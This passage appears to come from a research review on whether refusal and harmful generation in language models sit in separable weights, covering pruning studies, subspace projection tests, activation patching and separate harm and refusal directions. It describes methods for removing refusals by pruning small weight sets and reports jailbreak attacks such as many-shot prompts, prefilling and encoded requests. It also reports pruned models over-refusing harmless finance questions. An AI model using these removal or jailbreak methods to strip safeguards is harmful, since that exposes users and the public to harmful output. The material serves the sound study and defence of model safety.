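A perfectly stable region would have an IoU of 1. For the top 1% of weights by SNIP score in Llama 2 7B, the IoU was 0.29, and excluding the top 2% of utility weights lowered it to 0.18. Li and colleagues infer that the methods pick up patterns in each dataset rather than a general safety mechanism. The drop counts against the claim of a separable region, because the weights used almost exclusively for refusals should be its core, but they vary the most.

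The low NLSR figures are weaker evidence than they look, because two LoRA training runs can learn different thin matrices that have the same product. Comparing the matrices entry by entry can therefore miss a change that the runs share.

Much of the variation seems to come from the kind of data. Using SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B, Li and colleagues found that the overlap fell as they added datasets one at a time. The overlap among the utility-free regions fell by only 3.3% when the last dataset added was another sample from PKU-SafeRLHF, but by 23.7% when it was the original dataset, which comes from a different source. Nine of the ten datasets are therefore close to repeats of one another, and more varied data might have lowered the overlap further.

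They also built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs, violence or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, the more similar two datasets were in meaning, the more their regions overlapped, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. But these correlations come from only ten pairs of datasets, covering five kinds of harm, and the one for SNIP on Llama 2 7B could easily be due to chance. For SafeNeuron, with twelve kinds of harm, the correlation was weak (0.12 to 0.28).

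*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports a similar pattern with other scoring methods. In a Qwen3 model, the sets for hate and crime had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.445, and those for medical and legal requests had an IoU of 0.287, but the IoU between sets from different clusters never exceeded 0.13. This could be because the model recognises these subjects with partly different weights, regardless of which weights it then uses to refuse.

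### Regions made of layers

The first of SafeLayer's two stages compares the model's activations on harmless and harmful requests to find the middle layers where they begin to diverge. Li and colleagues repeated this with ten datasets and got much the same results each time.

The second stage is meant to find the region's exact boundaries. It scales the weights in a growing band of layers and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The original evaluation code wasn't available, and Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published counts with their own code. Different sets of questions also gave different boundaries. In Llama 2, refusals peaked when the band ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29, which doesn't fit the assumption of one continuous block.

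The stage that shows where harmful and harmless requests look different inside the model held up, but the stage meant to show which layers control refusals failed.

Other work has had more success tying refusals to particular layers by changing weights and measuring the effect. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, began with weights whose removal across the whole model disables refusals. In each of three models, removing only those in five to seven consecutive layers, or 11% to 16% of the total, worked about as well. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) instead transplanted weights to find which ones transferred refusals. In two model families, most of the effect came from the feed-forward parts, and layers 8 to 11 stood out repeatedly.

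Both results show that refusals can depend heavily on a few layers, which is evidence against the view that refusals are spread evenly through the network. Neither repeats Li and colleagues' test of whether new data leads to the same band of layers, so neither shows that the band's boundaries are stable.

### How much overlap chance would produce

Li and colleagues compare their figures with the ideal of 1. It is also worth comparing them with what random lists would give. Suppose two lists each hold a random fraction f of the weights. A weight is on both with probability f², and on at least one with probability 2f − f², so

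expected IoU = f² / (2f − f²) = f / (2 − f)

Two random lists that each contain 1% of the weights have an expected IoU of 0.01/1.99, or about 0.005. *Faithfulness to Refusal* reports the same figure, 0.5%, for a real list against a random one. The chance that a weight is on all of ten random lists is 0.01¹⁰, so even among seven billion weights, the expected number is practically zero. An IoU of 0.29 across ten lists is therefore far above chance.

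The IoU of ten sets is also a harsh measure, because a weight missing from a single list drops out of the numerator but stays in the denominator. For example, suppose ten lists of 100 weights all have 80 weights in common, and the other 20 on each list appear on no other. Then 80 weights are on every list and 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 are on at least one, so the IoU is only 0.29 even though any two lists share 80% of their weights.

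Other arrangements give the same IoU with a smaller shared core. There is a limit, however, to how little the lists can agree. If ten lists of equal length have an IoU of J, the average share that two of them have in common is at least

(20√J / (1 + √J) − 1) / 9

which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For J = 0.29 the minimum is about two-thirds. For J = 0.18, the figure without utility weights, it is about 55%, assuming that the lists remain roughly equal in length. These numbers fit a stable core with shifting edges at least as well as they fit the absence of any region. Li and colleagues allow for something like this themselves, suggesting that a safety region might be a rough area without a precise boundary.

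Random lists are too easy a baseline, though. One factor in a Wanda score, the size of the weight, is the same whatever text the model reads. Large weights on inputs that are usually highly active will score highly whether the text is about recipes or bomb-making. This probably helps explain why Wanda's lists overlap so much more than SNIP's, and why they lose about half of that overlap once the utility weights are removed. If every dataset pairs its requests with much the same short refusal, the lists may also overlap on the weights that produce "I am sorry".

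Harmless data gives a fairer baseline. Researchers could score the weights on several sets of ordinary requests, then measure how much the resulting lists of weights overlap with each other and with the safety lists. If two safety lists overlap no more than a safety list and a list from cooking requests do, their overlap is not evidence of anything specific to safety. If they overlap much more, the excess is specific to harmful requests or to refusals.

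In a crude comparison of two studies of Llama 2 7B, safety lists seem to resemble each other more than they resemble utility lists. Wei and colleagues' safety and utility lists shared between 37% and 54% of their weights, whereas Li and colleagues' SNIP safety lists must share two-thirds or more on average. However, the two studies used different data, and the similar refusals could account for some of the gap. Orgad and colleagues made the comparison directly for another behaviour, writing harmful answers. They found that lists from two kinds of harm overlapped far more with each other than either did with a list from trivia questions.

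Li and colleagues compared the ten lists but did not test what happens when the weights common to all of them are pruned. If pruning only those weights stopped refusals, the differences between the lists would matter little, but if it had no effect, the case against a single safety region would be much stronger. They leave the link between overlap and behaviour to future work. They describe their results as a diagnosis of how consistent the methods are, which does not overturn the effects that earlier studies demonstrated.

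### Directions in a weight update

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied how training changes whole weight matrices rather than looking for particular weights. Some defences assume that safety training moves the weights in characteristic directions, and that keeping later fine-tuning away from those directions will preserve refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with about one to seven billion parameters.

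Subtracting a base model's matrix from the aligned model's gives the alignment update:

Δ_A = W_aligned − W_base

Singular value decomposition breaks this update into directions and ranks them by how much of the change lies along each. The first k directions span a subspace, which is the set of all their linear combinations. If U_k is the matrix whose columns are those directions, then P_k = U_k U_kᵀ is the projection onto the subspace.

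They then fine-tuned the aligned models further, on mathematics problems, on harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful examples. Each run produced a new update Δ_T, which they added back to the aligned model in two ways:

- Parallel projection adds only P_k Δ_T, the part inside the alignment subspace.
- Orthogonal projection adds only (I − P_k) Δ_T, the part outside it.

If the subspace were specific to safety, the parallel version should preserve the effects of harmful training much better than those of mathematics training. The orthogonal version should remove the harm but keep the effects of mathematics training. To control for the amount of change, they repeated the tests with random directions from the alignment update and with a subspace from a random matrix. They also built a second candidate subspace by training base models only on safe answers.

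Updates within the leading directions had a larger effect than updates of the same size within random subspaces. This was true both of mathematics training, which improved mathematics more, and of harmful training, which did more harm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that a model is generally sensitive to change in these directions, which have no particular tie to safety.

The table shows results for the mixed training data, with half of the directions kept. Each cell gives accuracy on school mathematics, followed by a harmfulness score from 1 to 5, where higher is worse.

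| Model | Before fine-tuning | Leading alignment directions | Random choice of alignment directions | Random subspace | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.47 / 1.55 | 0.55 / 1.80 | 0.53 / 1.63 | 0.52 / 1.68 | about 0.60 / 2.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.61 / 1.47 | 0.65 / 1.69 | 0.64 / 1.62 | 0.64 / 1.57 | 0.73 / 1.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.74 / 1.30 | 0.75 / 1.60 | 0.76 / 1.46 | 0.75 / 1.48 | 0.81 / 1.96 |

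In the two smaller models, the alignment directions account for slightly more of the math accuracy and the harmfulness than the controls do. The 7B model fits the conclusion less well, because the same directions increased harmfulness without improving math accuracy. The differences are small, and accuracy and harmfulness are measured on different scales, so "equally" can only mean that both tend to rise together.

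Ponkshe and colleagues found that orthogonal projection did not separate the harmful part of a fine-tuning update from the useful part. As they removed more of the update, harmfulness and mathematics accuracy declined together. Removing the alignment directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate to removing random directions, but it lowered mathematics accuracy more.

They also compared the main directions of different updates. The largest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics training or, for the models trained purely on safe answers, between safety training and mathematics training. One would expect alignment and harmful training to overlap most, because they push the same behaviour in opposite ways. All the pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would. Training the models for safety with DPO gave the same results.

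### What a subspace test can miss

These experiments are a serious problem for defences that filter updates by direction. They are less relevant to Wei and colleagues' safety-critical weights, because a linear subspace is very different from a set of individual weights.

If none of the 4,096 diagonal weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is zero, setting them all to zero changes only about 0.02% of the matrix's weights. But the change has full rank, which means it reaches every output direction. A method that searches for directions can therefore make a tiny set of weights appear completely spread out.

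Wei and colleagues also used directions in their rank experiments, but they subtracted whatever lay along the utility directions before removing anything. Ponkshe and colleagues used the leading alignment directions whole, and found that these directions also serve mathematics. This is similar to the loss of general ability that Wei and colleagues saw when they pruned the top safety weights without protecting utility. Both groups found that the strongest safety components are shared with other abilities. They differ on whether anything specific to safety remains once the shared part is subtracted, which the projection tests don't examine.

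Ponkshe and colleagues extended the comparison to activations and found that activations from two sets of harmful prompts don't always resemble each other more than they resemble activations from harmless prompts. This is compatible with the work of Arditi and colleagues, who could turn refusals on and off with one direction in activation space, because the overlap measure averages over many directions. If two groups of prompts each use ten main directions and share nine of them, the overlap is 0.9, but the tenth could still determine whether the model refuses.

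### Pruning components that seem to matter

Some of the most direct evidence against a single safety region comes from models that take both images and text as input. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of LLaVA-v1.6-13B that affect refusals, using a method called activation patching. They ran the model on a harmless request and saved the output of each component, meaning the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer, plus the projector, which converts image data into a form the language model can use. They then ran the model on a matching harmful request, swapped in one saved output at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the model between refusing and complying.

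The projector had the largest effect, followed mainly by attention components in the middle layers. Elluru and colleagues used Wanda to prune half of the weights in each of the 30 highest-ranked components. They did the same to random groups of 30 components, and counted a refusal only if it was coherent.

| What they pruned | Genuine refusals | Incoherent replies | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
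| Nothing | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 30 "safety-critical" components | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.4% |
| 30 random components (average of ten trials) | 32.6% | 2.2% | 65.2% |
| The other 51 components | 27.7% | 12.6% | 59.7% |
| The projector alone | 35.8% | 1.0% | 63.2% |

Pruning the supposedly critical components did no more damage to refusals than pruning random ones. Elluru and colleagues conclude that refusals use a distributed pathway through the middle layers, which tolerates selective damage but not heavy pruning everywhere.

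The comparison is weaker evidence than the matching percentages suggest. Wanda removes the weights that matter least to a component's output, so each of the 30 components probably kept much of its function. Deleting the components entirely would be a stronger test. A random 30 of the 81 components would also include about 11 of the critical ones. The model refused only 39% of harmful requests before pruning, which left less room for a targeted effect to show. The larger damage from pruning the other 51 components is also hard to interpret, because that group is much bigger and many of the lost refusals became gibberish.

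Even so, the experiment shows why a ranking needs a random control. A component can carry information that changes the model's answer when swapped, even if the model still works with that component damaged. The result weakens the claim that refusals depend on these 30 components. Refusals could still depend on a much smaller set of weights inside them, which pruning by Wanda score would tend to spare.

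### Necessary, sufficient or unique

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three claims about a set of weights as one. A set is necessary if removing only that set stops the model from refusing. It is sufficient if it can produce refusals by itself or after a transplant into a model that does not refuse. It is unique if no other set could play the same role. Pruning tests necessity, transplants test a form of sufficiency, and repeated searches with new data provide evidence about uniqueness.

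A toy network shows how much these can differ. Suppose refusing takes three steps. Weight A detects harm. Weights B₁ and B₂ both pass the signal on, though either alone is enough. Weight C turns the signal into a refusal.

| Weights removed | Does the model still refuse? |
|---|---|
| A | no |
| C | no |
| B₁ | yes |
| B₂ | yes |
| B₁ and B₂ | no |

Removing any one of the sets {A}, {C} and {B₁, B₂} stops refusals. No two of these sets share a weight, so the IoU of each pair is zero. A researcher who finds A and another who finds C have both found a necessary set, and both can truthfully report that refusals are easy to remove. But refusing happens along the whole chain, so neither has found where it happens. Producing a refusal takes A, C and at least one of the B weights, so neither researcher's set is sufficient. Someone who tests the B weights one at a time will wrongly conclude that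 neither is involved in refusing.

Orgad and colleagues say their pruning method establishes "necessity but not sufficiency", because the model collapses when they keep only the selected weights and zero the others. The transplants in *Localizing Safety Alignment* come closer to showing sufficiency, though the transplanted weights still rely on a working language model around them.

There also seem to be several ways to remove refusals from real networks. Orgad and colleagues removed them from Llama 3.1 8B with Wei and colleagues' method and, separately, with one of their own. The resulting models behaved similarly, but the two sets of pruned weights overlapped by only 0.02%. On its face, this closely matches the toy example.

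The 0.02% overlap is hard to interpret because Orgad and colleagues don't say how they calculated it, and one set is about 2,600 times larger than the other. If 0.02% is the share of the smaller set that lies inside the larger one, the sets are almost completely separate. But if it is an intersection over union (IoU), a measure they use elsewhere, it can't exceed 1/2,600, or about 0.04%, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. A value of 0.02% would then mean that about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one, and the sets would be closely related.

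*Faithfulness to Refusal* gives cleaner evidence, because it compares sets of equal size and tests whether they can produce refusals. Two scoring methods each picked the top 1% of weights in four models. The two sets overlapped little, with an intersection over union (IoU) of 3% to 6%, about ten times the chance level, yet editing either one was enough to install refusals. The study concludes that "many sparse masks suffice", where a mask is a list of the weights to change.

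*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found similar redundancy among larger parts. The study started with a wide set of components involved in refusal and removed them one by one until a small working set remained. Removing any single component from the starting set made little difference in any of the models, much like removing B₁ alone. Changing one threshold in the search slightly changed the result. In one Mistral model, both versions had ten components but differed in one. The study therefore describes a family of closely related mechanisms.

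This evidence weakens the idea of a single safety region, but it doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues' main result. They showed that removing at least one small set of weights disables refusals while preserving most other abilities, and this can be true even if other such sets exist. Their proposal to measure brittleness by the size of such a set can also still work, because the smallest effective set has a definite size even if several sets share that size. However, a search may fail to find a set that small.

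If anything, having several such sets makes refusals easier to remove. In the toy network, protecting A does not protect C. Li and colleagues suggest that a model might also compensate for changes to one region by using other neurons for the same job. They note that experiments on freezing safety regions during later fine-tuning have produced conflicting results.

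## The case that alignment concentrates harmful generation as well as refusal

Most of the evidence so far concerns the weights that make a model refuse. A model that has stopped refusing must still be able to write the harmful answer, and Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights that let it do so. The group, which includes Boyi Wei, lead author of the 2024 study, reversed that study's method by pruning weights that help produce harmful answers. In models with safety training, removing a very small number of weights disrupted harmful answers while preserving most other abilities. In most models without such training, they could not separate harmful generation from other abilities as cleanly.

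They conclude that alignment training concentrates the ability to produce harmful answers in a smaller, more separable set of weights, an effect they call mechanistic compression. If they are right, safety training changes more of the model than one would expect from how easily refusals can be removed.

### A score that keeps its sign

Orgad and colleagues began with AdvBench requests and had a jailbroken copy of each model answer them. The loss L on such an answer is −log p(answer | request), which is low when the model finds the harmful answer likely. Wei and colleagues used the absolute value of the SNIP score, which shows how much a weight matters but not in which direction. Orgad and colleagues kept the sign:

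I(W_ij) = W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij

They averaged this over the calibration examples. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −W_ij, so to first order the loss changes by −I. If the score I is negative, removing the weight raises the loss and makes the harmful answer less likely, so the weight contributed to that answer. They kept weights with positive scores, since those made the harmful answer less likely.

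To find the weights to preserve, they scored weights on everyday instructions and took the absolute value, because a weight that strongly influences ordinary answers should be kept whichever way it pushes. They also regard the sign there as noisier and harder to interpret. They then subtracted one list from the other, as Wei and colleagues had done, and pruned the weights that rank high for harmful answers but not for everyday ones.

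Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the protected list holds only the weight with the highest everyday score.

| Weight | Value | Gradient on harmful answers | Signed score | Everyday score (absolute) | Pruned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.20 | 0.01 | yes |
| w₂ | 1.2 | −0.3 | −0.36 | 0.50 | no, ordinary answers need it |
| w₃ | −0.8 | −0.3 | +0.24 | 0.02 | no, it works against harmful answers |
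| w₄ | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.18 | 0.03 | yes |

Removing w₁ should raise the loss by about 0.20, which multiplies the probability of the harmful answer by e^−0.20, or roughly 0.82. An unsigned score would have ranked w₃ above both pruned weights, even though removing it makes harmful answers more likely.

### Harmful answers after pruning

Orgad and colleagues ran their main experiments on the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 2.5 32B. They removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. The 3% share in Wei and colleagues' study of refusals would be 240 million weights in a model of that size.

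StrongREJECT, an automated classifier, scored each reply from 0 to 1. A high score requires specific, relevant help with the harmful request, so a reply that merely fails to refuse scores low. The table shows scores before and after pruning under several attacks. The many-shot attack here uses a prompt containing 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
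|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot, 256 exchanges | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Translation with a role-play prompt | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Added string found by automated search | 0.281 → 0.002 | attack failed | attack failed |
| Encoded request | model can't decode it | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

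Llama did worst against the many-shot attack. With 16 exchanges in the prompt, the pruned model scored 0.245 and the original 0.218. With 32, the pruned model scored 0.282 and the original 0.303. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, so pruning had no measurable effect at these lengths. Pruning helped again with longer prompts, mostly because the original model got worse. The pruned Qwen models stayed below 0.05 at every length.

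All these attacks leave the model able to refuse, so pruning could have lowered the scores just by making refusals more likely. Orgad and colleagues ruled this out with a harder test. They first pruned away the model's refusals, as in the 2024 study, and then added prefilling, which starts the model's answer with a few complying words. On requests from HEx-PHI, Llama's score under this combined attack fell from 0.67 to 0.35 after they pruned the harmful-generation weights. The Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46 after the same pruning.

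Those reductions are real, but a score of 0.46 still means a good deal of usable help. They are also much smaller than the reductions on AdvBench, the list of requests used to select the weights. On that list, with refusals removed, the best settings cut the scores of all three models by more than 90%. Part of the effect therefore seems to depend on that list, or on the way the researchers started the answers, which also differed between the two tests.

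Pruned models that can still refuse go back to refusing, even after the opening of a harmful answer. Those that can't refuse often produce degenerate text, such as one letter repeated over and over.

The pruned models kept most of their general ability. Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 0.68 to 0.64, and its average on six reasoning and comprehension benchmarks fell from 0.63 to 0.58. Instruction following declined most, and when Orgad and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the pruned models refused too often. They then tested harmless questions about financial advice, a subject close to requests that models learn to refuse. Llama's refusals rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models rarely refused, but the 14B model now apologised in 73% of its replies, usually before answering.

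Some of the pruned weights evidently suppress refusals in ordinary use, so the set is not purely for writing harmful answers. A model that refuses most questions about personal finance would also have little practical use. Orgad and colleagues say their results offer insight, not a deployable defence. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples also restores much of the lost ability to write harmful answers.

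### Whether the weights are special

As in the vision-language experiment, a random control tests whether the amount of pruning explains the result. Orgad and colleagues removed the same number of weights from each matrix, matched for size but otherwise chosen at random. Harmful answers and general ability barely changed, which rules out that explanation. This test is easy to pass, though, because hardly any individual weight in a model this large matters on its own.

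In a more demanding comparison, Orgad and colleagues kept the top-scoring weights and pruned about as many ranked just below them. This reduced harmful answers less than pruning the top set did, and the gap grew under stronger attacks. The gap was wide in the Qwen models and modest in Llama, where pruning the lower-ranked weights also did more damage to instruction following. The ranking therefore does help identify the weights that matter most for harmful generation, but in Llama there seems to be no sharp boundary between those weights and the rest of the model.

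They also tested whether the method can remove any ability without damaging others. They asked each model 1,000 trivia questions, scored the weights that supported its answers, and pruned those instead. Factual accuracy and harmful generation fell together, roughly in a straight line. By contrast, removing harmful generation had little effect on factual accuracy until the pruning was severe. So the method doesn't isolate every ability it targets.

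Factual recall, however, may be inseparable because nearly everything a model writes depends on it, including harmful answers. A narrower harmless skill, such as writing recipes, would be a closer comparison. If pruning could remove recipes as cleanly as it removes malware, the result would be about narrow skills in general and have little to do with safety. Orgad and colleagues don't claim that harmfulness is the only separable ability.

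### One set for many kinds of harm

Small, unrelated sets of weights, one for malware, one for hate speech and so on, could explain all the results so far. To test this, Orgad and colleagues scored weights on one kind of harm, pruned them, and measured harmful answers of another kind. They excluded requests that belonged to both kinds, such as requests for malware that steals personal data when going from malware to privacy violations.

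The effect transferred across almost all the pairs when refusals were removed and the model was given the start of an answer. Pruning the weights that the researchers identified using malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. This fits the earlier finding that the lists of weights for two kinds of harm overlapped far more with each other than with the list for trivia.

It also contrasts with the findings of Li and colleagues on refusals, where lists from different kinds of harm often differed. The two results came from different methods, so they aren't directly comparable. They also concern different behaviours, so both could be true. A model could use separate cues to recognise malware and hate speech but rely on some of the same weights to write either. Those shared weights may mainly let the model keep writing fluently about something it has learned to refuse,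 rather than store harmful skill. The repeated letters and the new caution about finance would both fit that interpretation.

The harmful-generation weights are few, but they are spread across many layers. Orgad and colleagues could disable refusal by pruning weights in a short band of layers, but they could not disable harmful generation this way. In Llama, they had to prune weights in half the layers to match the effect of pruning across all of them. Pruning in the best quarter they found lowered the score only from 0.67 to 0.61. In the Qwen models, half the layers was not enough.

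*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) traces causal effects through a model's components and also describes a process spread over the network. Early layers detect that a request is harmful, feed-forward components in late layers form the response, and a few neurons in the final layer act as a gate that lets through either the harmful answer or a refusal. This account agrees with that of Orgad and colleagues more on what the steps are than on where they happen. Orgad and colleagues place the gate much earlier, around the middle layers or somewhat above.

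### Whether alignment causes the separation

To test the role of alignment, Orgad and colleagues pruned each model by varying amounts and plotted the fall in harmful answers against the loss of trivia accuracy. Harmful answers drop steeply with little loss of accuracy if the ability to produce them is separable from the rest of the model, whereas harmful answers and accuracy decline together if that ability is entangled with the rest.

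The table gives the largest percentage drop in the StrongREJECT score while accuracy fell by at most 0.10. All tests used prefilling. For the last column, the researchers also removed refusals, which they did only for models trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Refusals intact | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 57.2% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 94.9% | 97.0% |
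| Qwen 2.5 14B, pretrained | 97.2% | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, chat | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 18.3% | not tested |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 90.4% | 39.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 47.1% | not tested |
| Olmo 3 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, after DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

Llama fits the claim well. The pretrained Qwen model doesn't, because it is already as separable as the chat version. Orgad and colleagues point out that the pretrained model refuses, or at least adds warnings, in 48% of its replies before any pruning, and infer that its pretraining data contained examples of safe behaviour. That is plausible, but it means that comparing models within the Qwen family can't show much about what alignment adds.

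Mistral provides a contrast. *Mistral 7B* (2023) presents safety as optional, offering a system prompt for users who want guardrails. With that prompt on, the model still answered a harmless question about how to kill a Linux process (stop a program), which Llama 2 declined to answer. Orgad and colleagues tested a later version, trained to follow instructions but without explicit safety training. Pruning seemed to work on it as long as it could refuse, but the effect fell by more than half when refusals were removed. Instruction training alone is evidently not enough to concentrate harmful generation. Safety data did have some influence on this version, though, as 40% of its replies contained a refusal or a warning before pruning, and about 82% did afterwards.

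The Olmo 3 checkpoints are the best evidence because they follow one model through its training. After supervised fine-tuning, pruning mostly strengthened refusals, and much of its benefit disappeared when refusals were removed. From DPO onwards, pruning impaired harmful generation itself. Before pruning, the three instruction-trained checkpoints all scored between 0.60 and 0.64 with refusals removed, so starting levels don't explain the difference. The difference remains when the limit on accuracy loss is lowered to 0.05 from 0.10, which is large for a model that begins at about 0.44. With the lower limit, the figures are 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 83.1% after DPO.

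Orgad and colleagues propose that separation develops in two stages, with training first installing a refusal gate and further training then reorganising what lies behind it. One possible reason, which the study doesn't test, is that supervised fine-tuning only makes refusals more likely, while DPO also makes the rejected answer less likely. When the rejected answer is harmful, DPO acts directly on harmful generation.

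Safety training in particular may not be responsible for the change. *Olmo 3* reports safety prompts in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and one collection of requests that a model should decline supplied 10,957 prompts to supervised fine-tuning but only 2,203 to DPO. Most of the preference data had other purposes, including multi-turn conversation and shorter answers. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that without a controlled experiment it is hard to tell the effects of alignment from those of additional training, and that something other than DPO may drive the change. Training two copies of a model identically, except that one sees no safety examples, and then pruning both would settle the question.

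The separation also depends on model size. Among the Qwen chat models, harmful generation was inseparable at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with significant side effects at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion. So alignment training does not always produce the separation.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides some independent evidence that training reorganises how models handle harm. It divides the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B into regions and checks how often a region in one model corresponds to a region in the other. Across all regions, the correspondence was 34.5% before instruction tuning and 32.4% after it. For regions containing only harmful prompts, it rose from 18.7% to 43.9%. The two models came to represent harmful requests more similarly, but this finding does not cover how they generate answers.

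The separation doesn't track how safely a model behaves. Olmo 3's rate of unsafe answers was lowest after supervised fine-tuning, before the deeper separation appears. Latif and colleagues saw the same pattern on a second safety benchmark, AILuminate, where the rate was 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% in the final model. A developer who looked only at refusals would see no sign of the separation, and it wouldn't protect users, because the weights used for harmful generation stay in place unless someone prunes them.

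### Producing harm and recognising it

Pruning that stops a model from writing malware might also stop it from explaining why malware is dangerous. Orgad and colleagues tested how pruning the harmful-generation weights affected four abilities: producing harmful answers, refusing, detecting whether a request is harmful, and explaining the harm. The table shows the results.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
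|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 85% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Accuracy in telling harmful from harmless | 98.5% → 84% | 99.5% → 89% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Refusals to explain the harm | 50% → 100% | 1% → 99% |

Harmful generation collapsed, while detection and explanation declined much less. After pruning, Llama labeled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, and these false alarms made up most of its new errors. Orgad and colleagues suggest that an ideal safety system would understand harm without being able to produce it, for work such as content moderation. The pruned models retain much of that understanding, but it is hard to use in practice. They refused almost every request to explain harm, and gave explanations only when the researchers started the answer for them (last row).

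Pruning a different set of weights removed refusals and left harmful generation in place. Neuroscientists call such a result a double dissociation, when damage at one site impairs one ability and spares another, and damage elsewhere does the reverse. It is stronger evidence than a single removal because it rules out the explanation that one ability is simply more fragile than the other. The sets of weights pruned for the four abilities barely overlapped, with an intersection over union (IoU) below 0.033 for every pair.

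Removing refusals with Wei and colleagues' method also damaged the models' judgement of harm. The share of harmful requests that the Qwen model recognised as harmful fell from 99% to 18%, while Llama began to call 63% of harmless requests harmful. When asked why a request to pirate software was harmful, the altered Qwen model gave the ambiguity of the phrase "pirate software" as the reason, since it might refer to games about pirates. This damage is a problem for the view that refusals depend on a separable set of weights, and the usual utility benchmarks don't test for it.

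Pruning removed harm detection from Qwen with little other damage, but in Llama it also reduced trivia accuracy and coherence. In Llama, recognising harm seems hard to separate from understanding language.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Evidence from activations also distinguishes recognising harm from refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the fixed markers that the chat format adds after the instruction. They studied harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused.

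At the end of the instruction, the model's internal representation of a harmful request it went on to answer resembled those of other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, it resembled those of harmless requests that the model accepts. Wrongly refused requests showed the opposite pattern. So the model appears to register harm first and settle on a response a few tokens later. In Llama 2, the directions computed at these two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

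Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions differ in meaning. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a request to make a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of what it would do if it represented harmfulness.

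A reader of the authors' online summary objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, so the refusal direction may not have produced a refusal at all. The authors replied that the name describes what the direction does, and that it may work shallowly, by prompting words that usually express refusal. They expected that without the forced choice, the model would give a mixture of refusals and answers like "No". The experiment is therefore good evidence that the two directions differ, but weaker evidence that one of them carries a decision to refuse.

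Later work supports the distinction, with some exceptions. *HARC* found the same structure in five model families. In gpt-oss, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions. Pushing along the harm direction flipped 33% of Qwen 2.5 14B's judgements. An apparent effect in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared in a test that controlled for the size of the push.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the values along the harm direction depended on which token ended the instruction. If harmful and harmless requests in a dataset tend to end differently, a direction computed at the final token may partly measure the ending. Studies that measure harm at that position need to control for this.

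The signal that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones doesn't seem to come from safety training. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested 12 models, including base models, chat models and versions with refusals removed. Along the best linear direction, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one 98% of the time on average. Yet Orgad and colleagues' altered Qwen model failed to report harm when asked. Both results can hold if the information remains in the activations but the model can no longer use it.

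This separation helps explain why some jailbreaks work. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that certain attack prompts suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high. They used the harmfulness signal as a detector, which caught 75% of persuasion-based attacks in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built for the purpose.

### Emergent misalignment

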